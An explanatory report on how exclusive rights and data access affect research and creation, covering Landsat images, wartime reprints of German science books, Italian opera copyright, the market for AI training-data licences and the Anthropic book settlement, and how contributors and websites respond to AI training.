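Researchers with little money gained the most. A typical study needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 before 1995. Afterwards they cost $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them. Much of the growth came from lower-ranked universities and poorer countries. Researchers who had not published work using Landsat images under the private operator introduced 3,982 new study locations, about twice as many as established users did. They also studied new subjects, such as a disease spread by freshwater snails in China.

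Tyson and Sherry blamed the contract for the price rise, and a monopoly over a single archive is a poor test of a database right. The study still shows how high prices and a ban on sharing affect research, but it can't separate their effects because the price and the sharing rules changed at the same time.

The study also provides no evidence on whether privatisation increased the supply of images. The operator took over satellites and an archive that the public had already paid for, so restricting those images could not have encouraged anyone to make them. Higher fees might in principle have paid for later satellites, however.

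In 2008 the government made Landsat images free. NASA's *Landsat Science Team Members Support the Free and Open Landsat Data Policy* reports that use has since grown 20-fold and publications four-fold. This is weaker evidence than the 1995 comparison, because cheaper computers and better software would have increased use anyway.

### Satellite images and gold

Another Landsat study, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), measured the value of open data to companies. Geologists can use satellite images to spot faults in the Earth's crust, where gold often collects. Nagaraj divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across, and matched them to 740 significant gold discoveries made between 1950 and 1990. Some blocks had a usable image in 1972, but cloud or broken tape recorders on the satellites delayed images of others by years. Nagaraj compared discoveries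 in the two kinds of block before and after the first images arrived.

Once Landsat had mapped a block, the rate of significant discoveries nearly doubled. The share made by small newcomers rose from about 10% to 25%, according to *The Private Impact of Public Data*, the published version of the study. Large companies could pay for aerial surveys and kept the results secret, whereas small ones often relied on public maps. Large companies' discoveries also increased, by a factor of about 1.7 in the 2015 version, compared with 5.8 for small companies.

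Nagaraj estimates the gain at roughly $17 million per mapped block over 15 years. At that rate, eight blocks would have covered the programme's initial cost of about $125 million, although the estimate is of the value of the gold found, not of profit.

These results bear more narrowly on exclusive rights than those of the study of scientific publications. The experiment compares having an image with not having one, and the early images were cheap and free of intellectual property restrictions, so it shows how much an extra piece of data can be worth to people who did not produce it. A supporter of exclusive rights could take the large gains as a reason to encourage more data collection. But in this case a government had paid for the data, and small companies benefited because they could get it cheaply.

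### Wartime licences for German science books

During the Second World War, the United States suspended the copyright monopoly on German science books. From 1942, a government office seized German-owned copyrights and gave American publishers six-month licences to reprint the books unchanged. When a licence ended, the office could issue another. The scheme resembled a statutory licence because a public body gave permission without asking the owner.

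Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used these reprints to study what happens when existing work becomes cheaper to access. Their sample included 283 German-language books on chemistry and mathematics, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). The reprints cost 25% less on average. Biasi and Moser describe how they estimated the effect in a Cato Institute research brief based on an earlier version of the study.

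Biasi and Moser first compared how often authors writing in English and authors writing in other languages cited the same books. Those writing in English mostly worked in the United States and could buy the reprints, while the others were less likely to benefit. After 1942, citations rose by 80% more among authors writing in English. But science in English was growing anyway, so Biasi and Moser also looked at similar Swiss books, which the programme could not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons gave their preferred estimate, a 67% increase in English-language citations.

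Library records help explain how this happened. Cheaper books reached less wealthy institutions, and scientists within 25 miles of a library that held a reprint began citing it more than those farther away. Borrowing cards show that first loans began around 1946 and peaked around 1955, which matches the timing of the citations. The effect was larger in mathematics, where scientists need little besides books, than in chemistry, where they also need laboratories. Patents that drew on the books also increased, by about 15%.

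Biasi and Moser also estimate that each 10% cut in price led to 46% more citations. That is hard to reconcile with their main result of a 67% increase, because the average price cut of 25% would then imply an increase of more than 100%. The 67% figure is safer to use. The war may also have made imported books hard to find. If so, some of the benefit came from having copies at all, and a price cut in peacetime would not produce it.

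The German authors had already written their books and could hardly have foreseen the seizure, so the experiment measures the benefit of weaker copyright without the effect of reducing the incentive to write. A permanent rule allowing such licences might discourage some future authors, and this study can't show how many.

### Italian opera

The best evidence that rights increase supply comes from Italian opera. Napoleon's armies took Lombardy and Venetia in 1796 and joined them in a new republic, which adopted France's copyright law in 1801. Composers there gained exclusive rights for life, and their heirs kept them for another ten years. The Italian states that came under French rule after 1804 received different laws, which did not introduce copyright. For about two decades, whether an Italian state under French rule had copyright therefore depended on when that rule had begun.

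*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares the number of new operas in states with and without copyright. *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, their short account of the same research, reports that output in Lombardy and Venetia rose by 157% after 1801 relative to the other states. The full data covers about 2,600 operas in eight states between 1770 and 1900.

Operas written in the states with copyright also lasted longer. They were more likely to appear in a standard reference book of notable performances, to be performed at the Metropolitan Opera in New York in the 20th or 21st century, and to be on sale on Amazon in the 2010s. This is probably because copyright let composers charge for every later performance, which gave them a reason to write operas that theatres would want to revive. Without copyright, a theatre paid once, when the composer delivered the score.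 Rossini, annoyed by low fees in Naples, announced that he would give its theatres pieces with nothing new in them except the variations.

The 157% increase may not be entirely due to copyright. Only two states adopted copyright in 1801, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected opera. Composers could also have moved premieres between states. If two states each staged 20 new operas a year, and copyright in one led composers to move five premieres there from the other, the first would have 67% more new operas than the second (25 against 15), but Italy would have no more than before. Such moves could account for part of the increase, though they would not explain why the works lasted longer. Giorcelli and Moser found that creative output also rose when the remaining states adopted copyright between 1826 and 1840, which makes it less likely that the first increase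 came only from moved premieres.

Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit, however, from extending copyright beyond the composer's life, and later extensions coincided with a decline in new work. Under the 1801 law, a composer of average age could already expect about 39 years of protection after the premiere, and theatres stopped performing most operas long before then.

A longer copyright term adds little to the value of even a lasting success. If an opera earns the same amount every year and its composer discounts future income by 5% a year, extending copyright by half, from 40 years to 60, adds only about 10% to what the rights are worth at the premiere. The extension adds nothing if theatres stop performing the opera after ten years.

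### Why opera differs from a directory

The opera result is hard to reconcile with the European evidence on databases unless the two kinds of work differ in an important way. One difference is that someone has to set out to write an opera, while a by-product database is created in the course of other work. Most composers depended on income from their work, and they wrote more when that income rose.

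Composers also had few of the other protections that database publishers use. A finished opera needs no updates, so a theatre that obtained the score could stage it for years without the composer's help. Copyright therefore gave composers protection they had largely lacked, whereas the European database right added to protections that publishers already had.

Opera composers may also have depended less on the right to copy from one another. Giorcelli and Moser warn that copyright does the most damage in fields where new work needs access to old work. Science is a clear example, as are the scientific databases that Maurer studied.

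Some databases, such as historical catalogues, are more like operas. They can take years of original research and serve new customers for decades, and their compilers may have no other business to pay for them. The opera study gives some support to a right over these databases, but not over fixture lists.

The comparison gives less support for adding new rights for people who already have copyright. A novelist today is roughly in the position of a composer after 1801, and the further extensions that Giorcelli and Moser studied had little effect. But those extensions added income that was decades away and mostly hypothetical. A new right that brought in substantial money soon after publication could have a larger effect, but the opera study did not test one.

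### Weighing creation against reuse

The studies divide sharply according to what they measure.

| Study | What changed | Measures creation of the protected item? | Measures reuse? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Celera's control over genes ended | No | Yes | 20–30% less follow-on work because of control |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | Landsat images became cheaper and shareable | No | Yes | Publications on well-covered places roughly tripled relative to others |
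| Nagaraj | Landsat mapped a region for the first time | No | Yes | Gold discoveries nearly doubled |
| Biasi and Moser | US publishers could reprint German books | No | Yes | 67% more English-language citations |
| Giorcelli and Moser | Two Italian states adopted copyright | Yes | Only through repeat performances | 157% more new operas than in other states |

The four studies of reuse all found that people do more with data or books when access is easier. They cover different decades and fields, and three of them involve a change in price or terms of use. The one study of creation found that a basic right can greatly increase it. None of the five measured effects on both reuse and creation for the same items, and none tested whether an exclusive right leads people to compile more existing data, which is what the European database right was meant to achieve.

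It is still possible to work out how large the effect on creation would have to be. Suppose a right reduces the reuse of each item by a share *r* and increases the number of items by a share *g*. Total reuse stays the same when

(1 + g) × (1 − r) = 1, or g = r / (1 − r)

If *r* is 20%, the low end of Williams's range, the right has to increase the number of items by 25%. If *r* is 30%, the required increase is 43%. A somewhat smaller increase might be enough, because the new items would also be useful to the people who buy them directly. But the required increase could also be larger, because the new items may be less valuable than those people would have made anyway, and because the European right lasts 15 years, while Celera's restrictions lasted two at most.

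Opera would pass this test easily, even if much of the 157% came from composers moving their premieres. By-products such as fixture lists would fail it. For databases that companies compile as a business, the answer is unknown, because the Gale counts are too erratic to rule out an increase of 25% but aren't good evidence of one. A right cannot increase the number of items that already exist when it takes effect. Extending it to them can reduce their reuse, although it may persuade some owners to release data they had kept private.

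## What the market for AI training data pays for

AI developers have been buying licences from news publishers, image libraries and forums since 2023, and rightholders cite these deals as proof that licensing works. A licence fee adds to the supply of data only if it leads an owner to release data kept private, or pays for somebody to make or compile more. Otherwise, the developer is buying a copy of something that already exists. Developers also pay people to create data to order. This second market appears to be larger, and it doesn't require exclusive rights over facts.

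### The deals so far

There is no register of AI licences, so counts come from people who collect announcements and news reports. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a post in Rob Kelly's newsletter Media and the Machine, lists 91 deals as of June 2026. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as either Microsoft or Meta. News publishers accounted for 48 of the deals, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12.

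The total depends on what counts as a deal. *Platforms and Publishers* (Brown, 2025) had already counted 100 deals by February 2025. A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each announced one. That is a guess, but if it is roughly right, the lists leave out thousands of licences.

Developers are still signing new deals. In *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, Davies (2026) reported on 30 November that the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker had agreed a multi-year licence. Earlier that month, news emerged that Anthropic had bought election data from the Associated Press (AP), its first payment to a news publisher.

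Few prices are public. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals and found an amount for only 16. The table gives some of the best-known prices, drawn from that paper, the trade publication Press Gazette, *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) and a related database, Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals (2020–2025)*.

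| Seller and buyer | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | About $250 million over five years | Current and archived articles |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Training, summaries and excerpts |
| Reddit and Google | $60 million a year | Users' posts |
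| Shutterstock and Apple | $50 million | Images and video for training |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 per title | Books for training |

These figures are rough. News Corp's payment from OpenAI includes substantial credits for using OpenAI's software, so the cash is less than $250 million. The Open Data Labs database lists Informa's deal with Microsoft at $450 million a year, which is almost certainly a mistake, because Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the same figure for a different company's revenue. Company accounts are not much clearer. People Inc., a magazine publisher, reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta as a significant contributor, but that total also includes money from Apple News.

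For a large publisher, the fees are small next to its other income. News Corp's two deals bring in up to $25 million a quarter, about 1% of the $2.28 billion in revenue it reported for its latest quarter. Kelly points out that such fees are close to pure profit. The publisher has already paid for the articles, which it produced to sell to readers and advertisers.

### Is training fading from the deals?

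Developers use licensed material in two main ways. In training, they use a huge body of text to adjust a model's internal settings, and the model can then run without that text. In retrieval, the system looks up articles when a user asks a question and writes an answer from them, often with links. Retrieval needs a steady supply of new material.

By September Kelly's list had grown to 99 deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports his finding that training has become less prominent in them. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now "the emphasis" in roughly 40 to 50%.

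But one figure is the share of deals that include training, and the other is the share that emphasise it. Suppose nine out of ten deals include training in both years, but in the second year five of those nine put more weight on live answers. Only 40% of the second year's deals would then emphasise training, and comparing that with the first year's 90% would wrongly suggest a steep decline in the share that include it.

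Kelly's figures from June allow a fairer test, because they count the same thing each year, namely deals that provide live access or attribution.

| Year | All deals | With live access or attribution | Share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 2024 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| 2025 | 27 at most | 18 | At least 67% |
| 2026, projected | 36 | 34 | 94% |

Kelly gives no total for 2025 but describes a dip, so there must have been fewer deals than the 28 in 2024. Deals without live access, most presumably for training alone, fell from 17 in 2024 to at most nine in 2025, and Kelly's projections imply two in 2026.

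So announced deals for training alone have become rare, but some deals still include training. If 94% of current deals include live access and at least 40% emphasise training, at least a third must cover both. Kelly himself does not think training is finished.

The lists may also make the shift look larger than it is, because more than half of the deals involve news publishers, whose articles are especially useful for live answers. A company that buys recordings or spreadsheets for training has less reason to announce the purchase. One data vendor told Kelly that an AI company had bought a database of dog barks from him.

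### Does the money produce more journalism?

A fee for an archive cannot have caused anyone to write the articles in it, but a publisher that expects to sell next year's articles too might hire more reporters. Whether it does depends partly on how the fee is set. People Inc. describes its agreement with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under a flat fee, a publisher earns nothing extra for another article, although it might get a lower fee at renewal if it cut its output.

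Microsoft pays People Inc. for each use, and Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, according to usage. Publishers therefore earn money from an article if thousands of chatbot answers draw on it. Contracts like these give them more reason to produce new work, at least on subjects that people ask chatbots about, so they can expect to earn money more reliably from a product review than from a long investigation of a local council.

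Axios used funding from OpenAI to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, a rare example of an AI developer's money paying for new reporting. Axios already hoped to expand to at least 100 cities, so it might have opened some of these newsrooms later anyway. By contrast, the magazine publisher Future said its OpenAI deal was "not financially material".

Publishers may also doubt that the fees will last. One analyst told Digiday that early licences would probably pay the most, because models keep accumulating basic knowledge, and that publishers should take the money while they can. A publisher that agrees would be unwise to count on training fees when hiring permanent staff.

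### Images, video and forums

Shutterstock reportedly earned over $100 million from AI licensing in the year to June 2024, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI state of play for media businesses*. Its contributors had taken most of the licensed pictures for customers such as advertisers and magazines. The fees could encourage new photographs only if enough of the money reached photographers and they expected the payments to continue.

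Some payments for video increase the release of data without increasing its creation. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that YouTube creators were selling unused footage to AI companies. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the price of video at $1 to $4 a minute, so 50 hours of footage would sell for $3,000 to $12,000. Without a buyer, the footage would probably have stayed unreleased. But the sale releases it only to the AI company, not to the public.

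Reddit's users wrote their posts for free, mostly before AI developers paid for such material. In its stock-market prospectus, Reddit gave $203 million as the total value of its data licences, which last two to three years, and expected to receive at least $66.4 million of that in 2024. Jia and colleagues write that Reddit passed none of the money to users, but their statement that it had "banked" the full $203 million by early 2024 is misleading.

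Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts, so it could not sue an AI company for infringing that copyright, as Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*. It can instead sell reliable access to its servers. When Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for scraping the site, it relied on claims such as breach of its user agreement. Reddit's licence income may help pay for hosting and organising the posts, which is a compiler's work, but it gives users no direct reason to write more of them.

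### From Microsoft to an author

With books, we can trace a payment to the author. Microsoft pays $5,000 to train on a HarperCollins title, which HarperCollins and the author split equally. If the author has an agent who takes the usual 15%, the agent gets $375 of the author's $2,500. The author keeps $2,125, or about $700 a year over the three-year licence.

The deal covers older non-fiction titles, and each author can decline. These authors wrote their books without expecting any such payment. Future authors might take it into account, but $2,125 is only about two weeks' pay for someone who could earn $50,000 a year in another job. It could persuade an author to write a book that was almost worth writing without it, but it will not finance many new ones.

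### The Anthropic settlement

The best-known price for a book used in AI training is higher, about $3,000, and comes from a lawsuit against Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on books was fair use, which American law allows without permission, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

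The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limits the payments to 482,460 listed works. To be listed, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The court judged $3,000 reasonable partly because it was four times the law's usual $750 minimum for damages.

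The settlement price came from the damages Anthropic risked owing. US law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. For the works on the list, Anthropic would have owed about $360 million at the minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum. A company would pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of owing the maximum. The settlement also allots the same amount to every book, regardless of how much the book improved the model.

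Anthropic could have acquired the books legally for far less. The judge allowed it to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, as it had done with millions of volumes. At $10 a copy, the books on the list would have cost about $4.8 million, plus scanning. The rest of the settlement, about $1.5 billion, is the price of having used pirated copies. The settlement covers only past copying, so it does not license future use, and authors can still sue over later conduct or over what Anthropic's models produce.

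The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that the first payments reached authors in the week of 23 November, as scheduled on the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The first instalment is $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total. The rest will come from Anthropic's last $450 million, which fell due within 30 days of its stock-market listing in November, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

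By a rough calculation, the settlement will pay about $3,140 in total for each claimed book. The lawyers receive about $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, and running the settlement costs about $15 million. The estimate divides the rest among the 440,490 books that owners had claimed by April. It is above the headline figure even after fees, because nobody had claimed the other 9%. By default, an author splits the money equally with a traditional publisher, which leaves the author about $1,570, less than HarperCollins authors get from Microsoft.

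### The first collective licences

Most of the money so far has gone to large content owners. According to The European's *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Lemley says the market for training licences is "largely limited" to famous news sources and companies that aggregate large amounts of content. Columbia Journalism Review notes that most news publishers cannot afford a formal deal or a lawsuit. A collective licence could help them by letting one organisation negotiate for many owners and divide the proceeds.

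A few such schemes are operating, but some have yet to produce much income. ProRata, which runs an AI search engine, promised publishers half of the revenue from answers that use their work, and more than 500 publications had signed up by June 2025. As of September 2026, as far as Kelly knew, it had not yet paid them. In November Yahoo became the first licensee of another scheme, which its backers compare to Spotify. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes a description of how that scheme divides the money. A publisher's share depends on how much of its content the AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. An article used only to check a fact may earn less than one that contributes more to the answer.

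Money from retrieval can be shared by use, because the system can record which articles it looked up. Training leaves no comparable record, and Sag argues that nobody can reliably trace an answer back to the works that influenced it. A collective licence for training therefore has to divide the money in some other way. In 2025 Sweden's music rights society, STIM, launched a collective licence for training on songs that combines fees with a share of the AI company's revenue.

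Even a scheme that pays by use may do little for the total supply. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year into a pool, and a publisher earns $20,000 of it because its articles account for 2% of the uses. If the publisher doubles its output and its share rises to 4%, it earns another $20,000, but the other members together lose $20,000. Total payments rise only if better answers attract more customers and the developer then pays more into the pool.

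### Data made to order

Some of the data developers want does not exist yet. They may need, for example, step-by-step solutions to difficult tax problems or a doctor's opinion on which of two medical answers is safer. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit people to produce it, including annotators who label images or rate a model's answers, and professionals such as lawyers and bankers.

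Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI's revenue had exceeded $1 billion the previous year, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $450 million in 2025. Surge AI alone took in more than Kelly's estimate for the whole content-licensing market, which was $816 million a year in Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*. The comparison is loose because Kelly's estimate is old, most licence prices are secret, and the data companies earn part of their revenue by labelling material that already exists.

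Pay for data work varies widely. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors earned over $85 an hour on average and that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

This business avoids the problem that exclusive rights are meant to solve, which is that copying can keep producers from recovering their costs. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 legal problems with worked solutions, and each takes a lawyer three hours at $85 an hour. The lawyers cost $255,000. The company that recruits them and checks their work adds 40%, so the developer pays $357,000. The developer agrees to pay before the lawyers start, so they earn the same fee even if someone later copies the data.

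The developer also faces little risk from copying. The publisher of a trade directory has to sell copies, but the developer earns its money from the model and can keep its training set of legal problems on its own servers. Competitors can see how well the model answers legal questions without seeing the training data.

Developers take this secrecy seriously. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion in 2025, Google and OpenAI, both also customers of Scale AI, moved to cut ties with the company. Competitors feared that Meta would learn what they were working on. Reuters reported that Google had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million that year.

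The market relies on law, mainly contracts and trade-secret rules. For example, Scale AI sued Mercor in 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken confidential documents about Scale's customers. But these rules do not stop a competitor from hiring its own lawyers to write similar training problems.

Commissioning therefore produces new data directly, but does little to make it available to others. If four developers each order a similar set of legal problems for $357,000, they spend $1.43 million in total when one shared set would have been enough, and university researchers still have none. An exclusive right might not change that, because in Jones and Tonetti's model firms are reluctant to sell data to competitors even when they own it.

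The method also works only when one buyer values the data enough to cover its whole cost, as an AI developer might for legal problems. A novel or a local newspaper usually has to recover its cost from thousands of readers who each pay a little, so it still depends on some way of preventing free copying.

### Who gets the money

Two audits of licensing deals conclude that most of the money goes to those who aggregate data. Jia and colleagues found that only six of the 73 deals they examined mentioned sharing revenue with the people who generated the data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators.

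Jia and colleagues also compare the $677.3 million in disclosed deal revenue with the creators' share, which they say rounds to almost zero. This comparison is weak because only one of the six deals that share revenue has a public figure, which is $2,500. A HarperCollins author receives exactly that amount for one book, so it is probably a price per title rather than creators' total earnings. The audit shows that few sellers publicly promise to share their revenue, but it can't show how much creators have received.

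The effect on supply depends on whether the money reaches whoever decides to make more data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users together as creators who receive nothing from the licences. But News Corp decides how many journalists to employ, so a fee paid to the company could lead to more reporting even if no journalist gets a bonus. Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of its licence revenue, a share their union helped to secure. Reddit's users decide for themselves whether to write, and the fee paid to Reddit does not reach them. A commissioned expert is paid directly for making the data.

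### Do the deals show that the right works?

Rightholders argue that because developers have bought licences from some owners, the law can require them to buy licences from every owner. Sag disagrees because many of these deals pay for access or retrieval, and because negotiating a training licence is worthwhile only with the owner of a very large collection. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sag estimates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much. A year of the newspaper would make up about 0.0003% of the total, and a single book far less.

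Fear of lawsuits accounts for some of the deals. Kelly thinks OpenAI buys licences partly to reduce the risk of litigation. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the dispute by signing a licence. An exclusive right normally produces income because the owner can threaten to sue, so such payments are real sales, though critics of the rightholders' argument sometimes treat them as if they were not. These deals are good evidence that copyright, or uncertainty about its scope, transfers money to large publishers.

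Other payments have less to do with copyright. According to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026), media executives said in August 2026 that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair and planned no licences. No news publisher had sued Anthropic, yet it paid the AP for polling data on the night of the November elections. Under *Feist*, copyright doesn't protect the facts in a poll, so Anthropic was presumably paying to receive them quickly and reliably, much as subscribers to American databases do.

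Bargaining power also affects the price. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, while News Corp obtained about $50 million. News Corp has far more articles than most publishers, but it can also afford a long lawsuit. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed to the difference.

Contracts with separate prices for training, live access and the settlement of past claims would help to distinguish these explanations, and court rulings could too. If developers were mainly paying to avoid lawsuits, a ruling that training is fair use should sharply lower the price of training on freely available articles. The price of a live feed or of unpublished footage should hardly change. Researchers could compare prices before and after the June 2025 ruling if companies disclosed enough of them, but Jia and colleagues found no price for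 57 of the 73 deals they studied.

To find out whether licences increase the supply of data, researchers would need more than prices. They would have to compare similar publishers with and without licences, counting the reporters each employed and the original articles each published before and after the deals. Large publishers are more likely to get a licence and may be growing or shrinking for other reasons, so a fairer test might compare small titles that gained a licence only because their parent company signed one to unlicensed independent titles of the same size.

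## How contributors and websites respond when their data trains AI

Few of the licensing deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined pay the people who wrote the posts or took the photographs. Yet those people decide whether to make more. If they object to AI training, or no longer see the point of contributing, they can produce less or release less of what they produce. Uploads to a website fall either way, but a photograph kept on the photographer's computer might still be released if the terms improved, whereas nobody can ever use one that was not taken.

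### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a large stock-photo site whose contributors let people use their pictures for free. In 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train commercial AI systems. Christian Peukert of the University of Lausanne and four co-authors compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with other Unsplash photographers. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

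Afterwards, photographers in the dataset uploaded about 40% fewer new images than comparable photographers outside it and were significantly more likely to leave the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from Esade, the business school where one of the co-authors works. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, and people with more pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than those with fewer.

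The researchers also estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images on Unsplash by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%. These effects are much smaller than 40%, presumably because most of the site's photographers had no pictures in the dataset. A release that covered everyone's pictures might do more damage, though photographers might mind less if they did not feel singled out.

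The gap between the groups widened after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Photographers may have understood only then what the dataset was for. But image generators also compete with photographers, and may have taken more work from professionals than from amateurs. If the dataset contained more professionals, competition could explain some of the later gap. The decline before August 2022 is therefore better evidence of a reaction to training, although nobody asked the photographers why they left or uploaded less.

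Many of the photographers also post on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change. Esade takes this to mean that they did not move their work there. It also suggests that they did not stop taking pictures, since a photographer who had lost interest would probably have posted less on Instagram too. If so, most of the loss came from photographers withholding pictures from free public use rather than taking fewer. The check is imperfect, because people post snapshots on Instagram that they would never offer as stock photography, and these could hide a drop in more serious work.

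### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best-documented decline in contributions is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, according to *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023). The same study compared the site with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and with two mathematics forums, and estimated that ChatGPT reduced posting by 15.6%. The estimate is smaller than the raw fall of a third because it averages over the whole period and allows for changes on the other sites.

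Other estimates are somewhat higher. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a fall of 25% within six months, with the largest drops in posts about the most popular programming languages. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release than before, and 26% fewer questions with an answer the asker had accepted. Those before-and-after counts had no comparison group.

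The newest study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), follows the site for three years after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% by the end, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Questions also shifted from subjects that had been common on the site toward rare ones. The researchers found no similar shift between 2019 and 2022, so it was probably not just the continuation of an older trend.

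These figures are shares of all questions, so they do not show that people post more advanced questions than they used to. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions also fell, even though they made up 53.8% of the remaining questions.

Han and colleagues also conclude that the decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely in subjects on which Stack Overflow already held a lot of material, but their estimates do not support such a sharp contrast. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points for common subjects and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the figure for common subjects is statistically significant, but rare subjects account for about 0.2% of the labels that users attach to questions, so any estimate for them is bound to be imprecise.

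### Did contributors object, or did they no longer need to ask?

The evidence mostly suggests that programmers leave Stack Overflow because chatbots answer their questions faster, rather than in protest at AI training. Easy questions, which chatbots handled best, declined more than hard ones, and protesters would have no obvious reason to keep asking hard questions. Han and colleagues also cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, although AI developers trained on its posts too. People go to Reddit largely for conversation, which chatbots replace less easily.

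Some of the volunteers who write answers may nevertheless have withdrawn. In the count of posts before and after ChatGPT, answers fell more than questions or comments. If only the askers had left, one might expect each remaining question to get at least as many answers as before. But harder questions take longer to answer, and fewer people can answer them, so the larger drop in answers is weak evidence of a protest.

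The explanation matters because a right over training data would give askers no reason to return. They want to fix their code, not to earn a licence fee for the question. Their questions now sit in a chatbot company's records instead of on a public page, often followed by the programmer's report of whether the suggestion worked. Programmers may therefore be creating as much of this kind of data as ever, but releasing far less of it to anyone except that company.

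The evidence from Wikipedia is less clear. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews studies that loosely suggest that page views fell after ChatGPT's release, often for articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write. One of the studies found only minor drops, in some scientific topics, and described the direct effect of AI as uncertain. A fall in page views also does not show that editors have stopped contributing, though having fewer readers could eventually reduce the number of new editors, since people usually read Wikipedia before they edit it.

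*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) fits a mathematical model to monthly counts of Wikipedia's new pages, active editors and page views for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The model's coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22 between the two periods, while the one for AI contributions rose from almost zero to 0.96. But the counts don't show whether a person or a machine wrote a page, so the coefficients would also reflect anything else that changed the relationship between editors and new pages. They are consistent with AI replacing some human work on Wikipedia, but they don't measure how much.

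### Websites that turn AI crawlers away

Website owners usually cannot tell whether a model was trained on their pages, but they can try to keep those pages out of future training data. AI developers collect web pages with programs called crawlers. Owners can use a public file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers not to collect their pages, but a crawler can ignore the request.

The 2024 audit *Consent in Crisis*, led by Shayne Longpre, examined the robots.txt files of the websites behind widely used training datasets. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that, according to the audit, hardly any of the sites restricted AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, the restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in the datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service, which are written for people, restricted 45% of C4, a large collection of web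 text, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a later audit that found an initial surge in rules about AI crawlers, followed by slower growth. The audit also found a small but growing number of websites that explicitly invite these crawlers. In 2025, 9.5% of the websites studied in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) turned away the crawler of Common Crawl, an archive of the web that many developers train on. This figure can't be compared with the 2024 figure to measure how far restrictions have spread, because one audit weighted websites by how much text they held and the other counted every website equally.

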